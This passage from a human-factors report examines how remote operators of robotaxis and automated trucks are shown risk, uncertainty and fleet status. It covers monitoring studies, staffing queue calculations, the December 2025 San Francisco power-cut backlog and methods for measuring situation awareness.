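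Puphal, Hirano and colleagues (2023) went on to compare the risk a driver perceives with the actual risk in *Considering Human Factors in Risk Maps for Robust and Foresighted Driver Warning*. In one simulation, a motorcyclist changing lanes was unaware of a car behind. The system gave its warning about two seconds earlier than one that ignored the rider's mistake. The researchers gave the software the rider's error as an input, and no person took part. In a control room, software would have to infer what an operator had overlooked, perhaps from their eye movements.

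Drivers can use a graph of speeds because they control the speed. A remote assistant who can only approve or refuse a manoeuvre needs a simpler display, a timeline that shows when each road user will arrive and when the assistant's answer can take effect.

The operator can learn from a written explanation what a timeline cannot show, such as why the vehicle stopped. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of an Immersive Teleoperation Interface* (Bouzón, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual-reality interface in which the operator can request a description of the front camera image. A language model writes the description, which the operator can read over the scene and hear spoken. Participants reported feeling safe and in control, but they were judging the whole interface, including its gesture controls and physical feedback. Giving descriptions only on request keeps the screen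 clear. Because the descriptions cover only the front camera image, they may leave out a cyclist approaching from behind.

### How colours and old pictures mislead

Colour can show an object's type or its level of risk, even on the same screen. Brandt and colleagues used red and yellow to distinguish vehicles from pedestrians, and *From Awareness to Intent* used red for vehicles and obstacles. On a risk map, red usually means danger, so an operator who switches between these displays could read an ordinary parked car as a threat. It is safer to show the type of object by shape or label and keep strong colour for urgency. Brightness, line thickness or a symbol should also show urgency for operators who cannot distinguish the colours.

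Colours should change at the risk levels where the operator's action changes. If they run evenly from green at 0% to red at 100%, risks of 0.2% and 5% look almost the same, although a control room might ignore the first and sound an alarm at the second. Neutral grey is better than green for an area that appears empty, because the software may have missed someone there and grey does not suggest that anyone has checked.

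Smoothing stops the displayed risk from flickering but delays the display of real increases. If the display shows the average of the last two seconds and the collision probability jumps from 1% to 21%, it reads 6% half a second after the jump and takes the full two seconds to reach 21%. Designers can let the displayed risk rise at once and fall slowly, but a brief error then stays on the screen longer. Alerts should use the unsmoothed value, with a separate check for momentary errors.

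Slow updates cause a similar lag. In Graf's lane-change simulation, the software updated the predicted path every 0.4 seconds. In that time, a vehicle travels 1.7 metres at 15 km/h and 5.6 metres at 50 km/h. Drawing positions between updates makes the movement look smooth, but the information is no newer.

Overlays can also be misaligned with the video, because video reaches the operator later than small data packets do. If the software draws boxes at the latest positions of road users on video that is 0.2 seconds old, a box can be a metre ahead of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s and almost three metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The system should timestamp every image and detection, draw each box on the frame it came from, and use a separate dashed outline for the predicted present position.

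A frozen image is more dangerous than a delayed one, because an empty street looks normal whether the video is live or frozen. The display should show the age of the image. When the image is too old, the display should turn it grey and remove any approval button that depends on it. Overlays must stop moving when the image freezes, because their movement would make the video seem live.

### Drawing uncertainty

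Forecasts of other road users' positions become uncertain within seconds. If another car's acceleration is constant but unknown, with a standard deviation of 1.6 m/s², a strip that should contain the car's position 95% of the time is 3 metres long after one second and 28 metres long after three. A single dashed outline of the car's predicted position three seconds ahead would make the forecast look far more exact than it is.

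A display can show uncertainty about a road user's future position as a strip that lengthens as the forecast goes further ahead. When the uncertainty is about a choice, such as whether a car will turn or go straight on, separate branches are clearer than one wide area covering both, because the car will not drive between them. The more likely branch can have a thicker line, but an unlikely branch that crosses the vehicle's path has to remain visible. A shape that only a second detection method has found could have a hatched outline and a question mark.

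Shading by probability density has the same weakness as LAVQA's map. The colour can fade, making the road look safer, just because the forecast is less certain. An outline that contains a fixed share of the possible positions, such as 95%, grows as the forecast becomes less certain.

Tests of uncertainty displays have mostly involved people inside vehicles, with mixed results. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* cites one test in which a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased situation awareness and trust, and another in which an uncertainty display reduced trust. Trust scores alone cannot show which display is better, because lower trust is useful when the system is about to fail but harmful if it leads the operator to reject sound advice.

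*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) studied how pedestrians reacted when they were shown how certain an automated vehicle was about giving way to them. A pedestrian needs to know whether to step into the road, whereas an operator may have half a minute to work out what the software is unsure about and can ask for another camera view. The pedestrians' reactions therefore don't show how an operator would use a widening strip or a hatched outline that marks uncertainty.

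### How much to show

The argument for transparency is that operators can correct a mistake only if they can see it. Graf's symbols and the Coburg boxes support this argument, since both helped people answer questions about a scene or identify hazards. But both gave people a small amount of relevant information, and extra views can hinder them, as the rear view did in Mutzenich's experiment.

Graphics can also draw attention away from the road. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on something else, and it sometimes causes drivers to miss hazards. *Visionary Co-Driver* (2025), which describes a head-up display of potential risks, cites research on this effect in drivers using augmented-reality graphics. Graf's eye-tracking results are mildly reassuring, because people did not look significantly more at the area of the corridor when it was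 visible. But his simulator contained no unexpected pedestrians, so it did not test whether people would miss one.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount of information on the display should change during the job. Nine experts first rated 57 kinds of information as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at each stage, from automated driving to remote operation and back. The researchers then built two versions of a display, one that showed the same elements throughout and one that showed fewer while the vehicle drove itself.

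Thirty-six people used both versions online, clicking on photographs to guide a car about 50 metres through an American neighbourhood. Both versions received good usability scores, but the changing version scored significantly higher and people finished faster with it. However, everyone used it second, in the same scenario, so practice may explain the improvement, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. The experts had rated only permanent information, not short warnings, so their ratings do not show when a collision warning should appear.

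The evidence favors a sparse display that changes with the task over one that shows all the information the software has. The video should still stay visible at every stage, because it is the operator's main way to notice something the software has missed.

### A screen for a turn across traffic

The following design is an untested proposal. A robotaxi is waiting to turn left at a junction where the traffic lights have failed, and it has requested permission from a remote assistant. Two cars are approaching from the opposite direction at 10 m/s, one 75 metres away and the other 170. The turn takes four seconds. A parked lorry hides part of the pavement beside the crossing that the robotaxi will drive over.

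The front video fills most of the screen, with a view from a side camera pointing towards the crossing. Thin outlines mark only the two oncoming cars and a pedestrian near the planned path, because marking every parked car would add clutter. An outline changes from white to red only if that road user would conflict with the vehicle's turn. A small label shows the age of the video.

A bird's-eye view sits beside the video and faces the same way, so the operator can match objects between the two. It includes the robotaxi itself. In a review of camera perspectives for remote assistants, Schrank (2026) suggests that seeing the vehicle from outside could help people estimate distances. A line across the junction shows the planned path, and raw lidar points stay faintly visible in case the detector has missed someone. The pavement behind the lorry is hatched because it is hidden from the sensors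 and would look safe if left blank.

A timeline runs along the bottom. If both cars hold their speed, they arrive in 7.5 and 17 seconds, leaving an apparent gap of 9.5 seconds. If each could be travelling up to 20% faster or slower, the first arrives between 6.3 and 9.4 seconds from now and the second between 14.2 and 21.3. The timeline draws each range as a bar, and the space between the bars shows that the operator can rely on a gap of only 4.8 seconds for a four-second turn. A vertical mark at 6.3 seconds shows when a typical operator's answer would take effect, so the operator can see that it is already too late to turn before the first car.

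One line of text gives the reason for the request: "Traffic lights out. Crossing partly hidden by lorry." The operator can read it in about two seconds and know what to check. The screen has no collision percentage, because the timeline already shows what the operator needs for this decision, and a low figure could discourage them from searching the video for people.

The main button is labelled "Turn at next clear gap". The operator presses it to permit the turn but leaves the timing to the robotaxi, because it would be unsafe for someone who sees the junction late and responds even later to choose the moment. The robotaxi has to check the gap again before it moves and creep forward until its sensors can see behind the lorry. Two other buttons let the operator keep the robotaxi waiting or mark a place on the video where the software has missed a person. The permission expires after 20 seconds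 because the traffic and the people near the crossing may have changed by then.

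## Displaying a whole fleet and deciding how many vehicles each operator watches

A screen for one vehicle helps only after a person or software has picked that vehicle out of the fleet, and the fleet display supports that choice. How many vehicles one person can cover depends on the job. Someone who watches vehicles continuously must divide their attention among all of them, while someone who answers requests can serve a much larger fleet, provided that few requests arrive at once.

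### Four kinds of fleet display

A wall of video feeds shows the road around every vehicle, so an operator might notice a pedestrian the software has missed, or a car that has stopped without asking for help. This works poorly for large fleets. A 50-inch screen with 3840 × 2160 pixels can show nine feeds at 1280 × 720 pixels each, but 43 feeds at only about 550 × 310. An operator who looked at each of the 43 feeds for one second would see each car only once every 43 seconds.

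A map uses much less space per vehicle. General Motors' patent application *System and Method for Providing Situational Awareness Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle Operators* (2023) proposes a map with an icon for each vehicle, coloured by its "perceived risk". A second graphic can line up the icons in the order in which the vehicles need attention. The map helps operators spot problems that nearby vehicles share. For example, five red icons on one street suggest a blocked road. But the colour doesn't show what the problem is, and a red icon does not necessarily mean that a collision is likely, because the data for assessing "mission risk" can come from microphones and cameras inside the cabin as well as from lidar and brake sensors.

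*Methods and Systems for Dynamic Fleet Prioritization Management* (2023), another patent application, describes how software could produce such a score. A machine-learning model on the vehicle calculates a risk value from the vehicle's location, the time of day, nearby congestion, the free space around the vehicle and the type of manoeuvre it is planning. The vehicle sends this value with its request for help. The control room can then adjust the value for weather and use it to decide which vehicle an operator should help first. Patent applicants do not have to show that a design helps operators work better, so neither application is evidence that these displays help.

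A ranked list puts the vehicles with the highest risk scores at the top. It takes little space and an operator can read it quickly, but it does not show where the vehicles are. A request queue is short because it contains only vehicles that have requested help, but it omits any vehicle whose software has not detected a problem.

| Display | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Video wall | Watching a handful of vehicles for anything odd | Small pictures and long gaps between glances |
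| Map with coloured icons | Spotting a problem that affects one area | The colour does not show what is wrong |
| Ranked list | Choosing which vehicle to open next | Depends entirely on the score |
| Request queue | Sharing out requests among operators | Omits vehicles that do not ask |

In a single control room, the fleet manager could use the map and the list while remote operators work through the queue. *Autonomous Vehicle Remote Support Mapping Interface* (Pedersen, 2020) proposes a similar division, in which each first-level control station displays its own share of the vehicles and a second-level station has an overview.

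### What a ranking by risk hides

A list for operators should rank vehicles by the harm an operator could prevent, which is the collision probability times the severity times the chance that the operator's response would work. Ranking by collision probability alone may put a vehicle that nobody can help at the top. For example, if car A has a 30% chance of a collision within three seconds and car B is waiting for permission to make a turn that carries a 4% risk, an operator who needs six seconds to respond can do nothing for car A, but can remove car B's risk by refusing the turn.

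A single score also combines different problems. A robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station may need to be moved before any other car in the fleet, even if it has almost no chance of a collision. Separate columns for collision risk, obstruction and passenger problems would show why each vehicle is on the list.

Some dangers appear only when the operator considers several vehicles together. If twenty cars each have an independent 1% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is about 18%, yet all twenty could be near the bottom of a list ranked by risk. Small risks across several cars might also share a cause, such as a flooded road or a faulty software update, that one decision could fix. Vehicles can also block each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, so staff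 might have had to free particular cars first. Staff cannot work out that order from a ranking that scores each car separately.

Operators can easily mistake a missing score for a low one. If a car loses its connection while its risk is 1%, it may stay near the bottom of the list for as long as the old figure remains. The display should group disconnected cars separately and show when each was last in contact.

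The list can also rank vehicles more finely than the risk estimates justify. A car at 5.1% appears above one at 4.9%, even though the difference is smaller than the likely error in either figure. If the list re-sorts several times a second, the operator may click on the wrong row. Grouping vehicles into broad risk bands, with the longest-waiting vehicle first in each band, would keep the order steadier and stop a low-risk car with passengers from waiting indefinitely.

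### Watching three to nine cars in Coventry

Earlier estimates of how many vehicles one person can watch ranged from two to twelve, partly because most studies had combined watching the vehicles with helping them. Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University ran an experiment that tested only watching. They reported the effect of fleet size in *Overloaded, Underloaded or in Control* (2025) and the effect of one part of the display in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026).

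The 24 participants sat in front of a 50-inch screen divided into equal panels, each playing video of one simulated car driving around Coventry. Each person did four 15-minute trials, with fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars. When a car seemed stuck or had stopped driving itself, the participant assigned it to an imaginary second operator and went back to watching.

The cars stopped often, for about 20 seconds on average. Roughly once every ten minutes, each car made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds. The researchers designed these longer stops to tempt people to intervene. The car signalled for help, stayed still after the traffic lights turned green, was blocked at a junction, or stopped with no reason given. With nine cars, one of these longer stops happened almost every minute.

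Each panel had a forward video, a stopwatch that ran while the car was stationary, and a text message giving the reason for the stop, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights". If the car's software judged that it needed help, the message said so. The panel also had a coloured border:

| Border | Meaning given to participants |
|---|---|
| Green | The car is not stationary |
| Amber | The car has stopped, but probably only for a while |
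| Red | The car has stopped and cannot tell whether it will be able to move |

Bogg and Birrell call these colours levels of "risk", but they mean the risk of being stuck, not of colliding. A car with a green border could be two seconds from hitting a cyclist, while one with a red border might be waiting safely for a crowd to cross. The experiment shows how people look for stranded cars, but not how many vehicles they could protect from crashes.

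Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and people monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for problems and handing over cars that needed no help. The abstract of *Overloaded, Underloaded or in Control* says people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant loss of performance, but Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) says performance "dropped considerably" at that number. Planning for five to seven cars per operator, with nine only as a brief peak, would be consistent with the first account and cautious in light of the second.

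According to Coventry University, people took 13 seconds on average to respond. They were probably right to wait for some of that time, because most stops ended by themselves. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 180 metres in 13 seconds, so a person who responds this slowly could not be relied on to prevent a collision.

The figure of five to seven also depends on how often the cars need attention. At one tempting stop per car every ten minutes, a fleet of 43 would produce 258 an hour. Commercial fleets may produce far fewer, which would let one person watch more vehicles but would also leave long stretches in which nothing happens. The participants were experienced drivers but had little experience of monitoring, and a 15-minute trial provides little evidence of how well people monitor in the last hours of a shift.

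Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, note that some commercial models would give each operator more than 30 vehicles, and question whether remote operation should be scaled up in this way. The Coventry result counts against asking one person to watch 30 feeds. It applies much less to companies whose staff only answer requests, because they don't have to notice anything until a vehicle sends one.

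### When the amber border was missing

The amber border normally appeared once a car had been stationary for ten seconds. To test whether it helped, Bogg and Birrell turned it off for the final stop of one car in each trial. People intervened more often without the border, both at stops designed to need a response (*p* = 0.004) and at ordinary long stops that needed none (*p* = 0.002). Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook more cars that needed help.

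The amber signal therefore prevented some unnecessary interventions but also some that the researchers had wanted. Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel pressure to act when a situation stays unresolved, and that amber relieved this pressure by making the car seem "aware" of its situation.

The experiment cannot rule out a simpler explanation. The border did not change colour when the car stopped, so it presumably stayed green, which participants had learned meant the car was moving. But the video and stopwatch showed that it was stationary. Participants could reasonably have taken this contradiction as a sign of a fault and called for help. There were also few altered stops, with four per participant, two of each kind, and they always came at the end of a car's run.

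The text messages had a stronger effect than the colour. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a car displayed a request for intervention, and left the car alone 94% of the time when it did not. Leaving it alone was usually correct, because most stops were harmless. But in some of the staged problems, cars needed help and displayed no request, and *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* gives no separate figure for those. People who follow the vehicle's message this closely may be a poor safeguard when the message is wrong.

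People were also more likely to intervene the longer a car stood still (*r* = 0.83). Stops to pick up or drop off passengers lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless interventions, compared with 22% for traffic lights, 17% for congestion and 6% for pedestrians in the road. Participants said they could not tell whether a passenger stop was going well, and one began to suspect a malfunction as the seconds passed. Some asked for cabin video or more messages. A simple update such as "Passenger boarding, door open" would probably have prevented many of these interventions.

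Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a confirming message when it is working as expected and no message when it is unsure. This follows from their result, but silence is an unsafe way to signal doubt, because a broken connection also produces silence and an operator with many vehicles may not notice a missing message. An explicit message such as "Unsure why traffic is not moving" would avoid both problems, though it would need testing to see whether it makes people intervene too often.

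### Ten trucks at Scania

In a simulator study at the truck maker Scania, fifteen people recruited within the company, mostly from research and development, each supervised ten automated trucks running between two freight hubs. They had to keep the trucks evenly spaced, respond to alerts, and sometimes assist or drive a truck. In one event, a bathtub lay in the road and the participant gave a truck permission to cross the side line to get round it. In another, a truck's sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, so the participant drove the truck through it.

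Several participants thought that one person could easily monitor ten trucks as long as nothing else was going on, but they worried about several trucks having problems at once. Some also missed alerts, which appeared with a sound in a banner at the top of the screen and vanished after a few seconds, although they remained in a list. Participants wanted the system to show which alerts justified dropping the current task. The researchers concluded that priorities should reflect the effect on the whole operation, because a truck stuck at a hub entrance can quickly delay many others.

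The hardest event to diagnose was when roadworks slowed the trucks down. It produced no alert and would not have appeared in a request queue. The only sign was a growing delay shown in the vehicle list.

Participants made little use of the map. They preferred a diagram showing the time between trucks, because a short distance inside a hub could take longer to drive than a long one on the motorway. The diagram suited the task of spacing out trucks on a single route. Robotaxis are scattered across a city, where a map is more likely to show a problem that several vehicles share, so the finding supports matching the display to the task rather than dropping maps.

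The sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and some participants already reported being bored. Switching between monitoring, assisting and driving caused no obvious trouble. The study used only one fleet size and had no comparison group, so it does not show that ten trucks is a safe number.

### Supervising merges at 1,097 places

A control room could assign a person to a vehicle only for its riskiest moments instead of watching it continuously. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) estimates how many people this would take for automated vehicles merging on Californian interstate highways. The study used sensor counts from 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a day's traffic in a simulator, covering 1,097 merge points in three counties.

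In the simulation, a merging vehicle needs a supervisor only if it and a vehicle in the lane it is joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds. The distance a vehicle could cover in *h* seconds is *vh* + ½*ah*², where *v* is its speed and *a* its maximum acceleration. A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s with a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s² could cover 150 metres in five seconds. If no other vehicle is close enough, the merge is like driving on an empty road and nobody watches it.

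The table shows the results when a quarter of the traffic was automated and the vehicles did not communicate with each other.

| County | Merge points | Average number of supervisors busy | Most needed at once | Most needed if every automated vehicle had its own supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 192 | 7.2 | 24 | 3,406 |
| San Bernardino | 289 | 5.7 | 22 | 3,400 |
| Los Angeles | 616 | 8.1 | 32 | 5,067 |

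Supervising only the risky merges cut the peak number of supervisors needed by more than 99%. The peak fell further in most cases when automated vehicles shared their plans and moved over to make room. With three-quarters of the traffic automated, this cooperation reduced the peak in Los Angeles from 67 supervisors to 38, while average speed dropped by only half a per cent.

The peaks are three to four times the averages, and chance alone cannot explain the gap. If merges arrived independently at a steady rate that kept 8.1 supervisors busy on average, needing 32 at once would be practically impossible. Traffic has busy periods, such as the afternoon spike in Los Angeles. A company that staffed for the daily average would leave many merges unsupervised when the roads were fullest.

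Hickert and colleagues also found that one team covering all three counties would need fewer people than three separate teams, because the counties do not all peak at the same time. The saving grew with the level of reliability required. They calculated this with a formula for the share of vehicles that go unsupervised because every supervisor is busy. The paper's printed estimate of the service rate is actually its inverse, the average time per merge, so anyone reusing the formula should check the units.

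The simulation gives a lower limit on staffing because it leaves out breaks and the time people need between tasks. It also assumes that a supervisor can be useful within five seconds. Hickert and colleagues support this with takeover times from drivers inside their cars, and with a report that the robotaxi company Cruise answered 98% of its remote sessions within three seconds. After answering, however, a supervisor still has to understand the scene. Vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as the formula allows, so supervisors would often have somewhat longer than five seconds, but the study contains no evidence that a supervisor connected at that point could prevent a crash.

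### Staffing for fifty requests an hour

When operators answer requests from vehicles, a company can estimate how many operators it needs from the rate of requests and the time each one takes. If a fleet sends 50 requests an hour and each occupies an operator for 90 seconds, there are 4,500 seconds of work in every hour, or 3,600 seconds, so on average 1.25 operators are busy.

The number of vehicles that produce 50 requests an hour depends on how often their software needs help. Cruise's cars needed one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, according to news reports cited by Hickert and colleagues. If the cars averaged 10 mph, 50 requests an hour would come from 12 to 25 cars. If each car asked for help once every two hours, the same number of requests would come from 100 cars.

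Two operators could do all the work, but requests arrive irregularly, so some would find both of them busy. Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to calculate how many:

*P*(wait) = *X* ÷ (*S* + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ ÷ *c*!) × *c* ÷ (*c* − *a*)

Here *a* is the average number of busy operators (1.25), *c* is the number on duty, and *S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for *k* from 0 to *c* − 1. With two operators, *X* is (1.5625 ÷ 2) × 2 ÷ 0.75, or 2.083, and *S* is 1 + 1.25, or 2.25, so 2.083 ÷ (2.083 + 2.25), or 48%, of requests wait.

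| Operators on duty | Share of time each is busy | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Still waiting after a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 48% | 58 s | 29% |
| 3 | 42% | 16% | 8 s | 5% |
| 4 | 31% | 4% | 1 s | 1% |

Cutting the team from three operators to two would increase the average wait sevenfold, even though three operators are idle more than half the time. Average workload is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to remove the third operator.

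When a team is near capacity, small changes in workload can greatly affect waiting times. If each request took 120 seconds instead of 90, 76% of requests to a two-operator team would have to wait, and the average wait across all requests would be about four and a half minutes. Breaks also increase the number of operators needed. At May Mobility's ratio of ten minutes off for every 75 worked, keeping three operators at their desks requires 3.4 on shift.

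Larger teams are more efficient, as in the merge simulation. If one team of four operators handled 100 requests an hour, 32% of requests would have to wait, compared with 48% if two separate teams of two handled 50 each.

Collision alerts from a risk display would add to the same workload. Sixty alerts an hour, each taking 20 seconds to check, would take up another third of one operator's time and, with three operators on duty, raise the share of requests that wait from 16% to about 27%. Urgent alerts need to go to the front of the queue, or to someone who is not handling ordinary requests, because a collision alert would often expire within 20 seconds. In the original example with three operators, two-thirds of the requests that have to wait are still waiting after that time.

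The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that every request waits until someone answers it. The last assumption is too pessimistic for a company such as Waymo, whose vehicles resolve most of their requests before an agent does, but the assumption that requests arrive independently can be far too optimistic.

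### When the requests arrive together

Suppose a power cut makes 40 cars request help at once, with three operators on duty. If each request takes an operator 90 seconds, the average wait is over nine minutes, and the last car waits nineteen and a half minutes. These figures assume that no other requests arrive in the meantime.

A lasting rise in demand is worse than a single burst. Three operators can complete 120 requests an hour. If cars send 150 an hour, the queue grows by 30 every hour, and after two hours a new request joins 60 others and waits half an hour. Erlang C does not apply in this case because it describes a queue that reaches a steady state, and this queue keeps growing.

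On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a person's confirmation that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and then a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion on streets that were already jammed.

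Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked well during smaller outages. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. Because the requests all had the same cause, more cars sent requests at once as the fleet on the road grew.

The average workload would not have predicted the backlog. According to The Voice of San Francisco, just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 90-second check, spread evenly over those eleven hours, the checks would have kept about 16 people busy. Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later. Either many requests came at once, or each took much longer than 90 seconds, or far fewer than 70 people were free to answer them. Waymo has not published the figures that would show which explanation is correct. According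 to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo's representatives declined at a hearing in March 2026 to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or to say how long the stopped cars had blocked traffic.

Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, told the hearing that the cars had coped with the early stages of the blackout and that the trouble grew in the evening. Delays probably caused further delays. A car waiting at a junction for an answer blocks the cars behind it, which may then need help with an unexplained obstruction. Operators also take longer to understand a more complicated scene. Erlang C doesn't account for these extra requests or the longer time needed to handle each one.

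The hearing's official summary says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but in the underlying data that figure is the number of stoppages, about two for each car that entered the area. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. None of these harms was a collision, so a fleet display that ranked cars only by collision risk would have put many of the cars that did the most harm near the bottom.

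More remote operators would not have freed every car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that people had to retrieve about 60 of them by hand, and that a fire department official told the hearing that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled vehicle. Cars that need a field crew form a second queue with its own limits, so the fleet map should show where the crews are and which cars are waiting for them.

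### Reducing the number of decisions

No company is likely to keep enough staff on duty for the worst hour of the year, so it needs ways to reduce requests to the control room. Waymo's main change was to send its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes many of the checks, but it leaves more decisions to the cars' software at junctions where other drivers may ignore the four-way-stop rule. Waymo also told the hearing that it had set up a kind of triage for operational problems.

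Another way is to make one decision for many vehicles. *Batch Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a patent application, describes a server that receives information affecting part of a fleet and sends a single command, such as to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, to every vehicle that meets set conditions. On a fleet map, an operator could draw a boundary around the blacked-out district and order the cars inside it to pull over. The conditions need to be chosen carefully, because a command to stop at once would endanger a car in the middle of a junction or on a railway crossing, and hundreds of parked cars can still block a fire engine.

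The company can also stop sending cars into the area. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the outage looked like an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo explained at the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. Refusing new trips while finishing current ones would have been consistent with both views.

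A fleet display could prompt that decision early, using the same figures as the staffing calculation. Three operators can complete 20 requests in ten minutes, and a fleet that sends 50 an hour produces about eight in that time. If the display warned the fleet manager whenever 20 or more requests arrived within ten minutes, chance alone would set it off about once in 2,400 ten-minute periods, or once every two and a half weeks of continuous service. During a district-wide power cut, the warning would come within minutes, before most of the cars had joined the queue.

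## Testing what operators understand and how they act

An accurate risk display can still fail to help, because the operator may misread it, ignore it or stop looking at anything else. Researchers can find out which of these happens only by testing the display with people. They can do this in several ways, and a display that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

### Pausing the scene to ask questions

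Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know about a scene at a given moment. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screen and asks questions that have right and wrong answers. For the robotaxi waiting behind a delivery van, the questions might be where the cyclist is, why the van has stopped, and whether the cyclist will arrive before the robotaxi has passed the van. Each question covers one of Endsley's three levels.

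*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) tested 66 people on a different job, working with simulated ground robots. The simulation paused five times in each run, and participants answered questions about what they perceived, what it meant and what would happen next.

Blanking the screen during questions can affect the results of an awareness test. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021), a review of awareness measures for remote drivers, describes an experiment in which experienced drivers answered better than novices when the screen went black. The difference disappeared when the last picture stayed on the screen, presumably because novices could then look for the answers.

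SAGAT works only in simulators or with recordings, because traffic on a public road can't be paused. Critics say that the pauses disturb the task, although Linkov and Vanžura report that Endsley reviewed studies of this problem and found no harm to performance. In a variant, the operator answers the questions while the task continues, which avoids the pauses but gives the operator a second task.

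The three levels may not be separate abilities either. Mutzenich wrote 48 questions about driving videos, 16 for each level, and analysed which ones the same people tended to get right. The answers fell into four loose groups by topic, such as anticipated hazards and other road users, and most groups included questions from more than one level. A test's "prediction score" may therefore not measure prediction alone.

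### What ten viewers described

Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked open questions, which let participants choose what to mention instead of limiting them to topics the researchers had thought of. Ten British drivers watched eight silent videos filmed from a car on motorways, main roads, country lanes and residential streets. After each video, they recorded spoken answers to two questions, about what was happening and what would happen next.

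When describing the present, the drivers talked mostly about the road (30% of the items they mentioned), manoeuvres (23%), their own position and decisions (21%) and other vehicles (21%). Pedestrians and other road users made up 5%, partly because the videos contained few of them. When predicting what would happen next, the drivers talked mainly about what their own car would do (43%). Other road users' actions made up 25%. Hazards came up mainly in the predictions.

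Some of what they described was not in the videos. One person mentioned a second roundabout that did not exist. Another said that a car had flashed its lights, and in a different video wrongly believed that her own car was going a lot faster than 30 mph. A third said he had indicated before passing a parked vehicle, which the video could not have shown. One driver saw an ambulance and expected an accident further on, but none appeared. People apparently filled the gaps with what normally happens on a road. A remote operator might also "remember" a hand signal that a cyclist never gave.

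The drivers also differed greatly in how much they mentioned. One reported 90% less than another, and a minority left out a refuse truck abandoned on the verge. Some of this difference may reflect how people talk rather than what they noticed. Free description would therefore be a poor way to score individual operators, but it can show what SAGAT leaves out. For example, Mutzenich and colleagues point out that someone who correctly expects nothing to happen could score zero on SAGAT because they name no object or event.

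The study had ten participants, none recruited as remote operators, and the videos included no roadworks, which are among the most common reasons a vehicle needs help. The percentages are a guide to what ordinary drivers notice without prompting on the types of road shown in the videos.

### Asking people how aware they felt

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is quicker, because people rate their own awareness after the task. In the ten-item version, three items cover how much the situation demanded (*D*), four cover how much attention the person could supply (*S*), and three cover how well they understood it (*U*). The score is

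*SART* = *U* + *S* − *D*

where each letter stands for the sum of its items. The obvious weakness is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who never saw the cyclist may feel that the scene was simple and well understood, and so get a high score.

According to Linkov and Vanžura, Endsley found that self-ratings do not correlate with SAGAT and concluded that self-ratings measure confidence. High confidence combined with low awareness is particularly dangerous. Mutzenich cites a simulated flight task in which overconfident fighter pilots survived fewer missions.

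In Mutzenich's own experiment, 94 drivers watched 16 videos, typed answers to three questions about each, and rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 4. They got about half of the answers right. When Mutzenich counted only correct answers given with a confidence of 3 or 4, the scores fell by more than 25%, so the drivers had partly guessed many of their correct answers.

The drivers also rated how immersed they felt, giving the highest ratings to videos with a rear view and no sound (21.5 out of 100) and the lowest to those with sound and no rear view (18.3). Both ratings are low, and Mutzenich suspects that some people misread the scale. A designer who had asked only about immersion would have kept the rear view, even though it lowered the drivers' scores on the questions.

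The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), the standard questionnaire for workload, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. A low score is hard to interpret because it can come from a helpful display or from an operator who has stopped paying attention. Mutzenich used only the question about mental demand. The average answer was between 63.9 and 65.9 out of 100 in all four conditions, and the differences were not significant. These scores did not show that the rear view had made people's understanding worse.

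Awareness can also fall as workload rises. It fell by about 20% in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), where people operated unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Monitoring driverless vehicles is a different job, but the result is a reason to measure both workload and awareness.

### Higher awareness with the screens off

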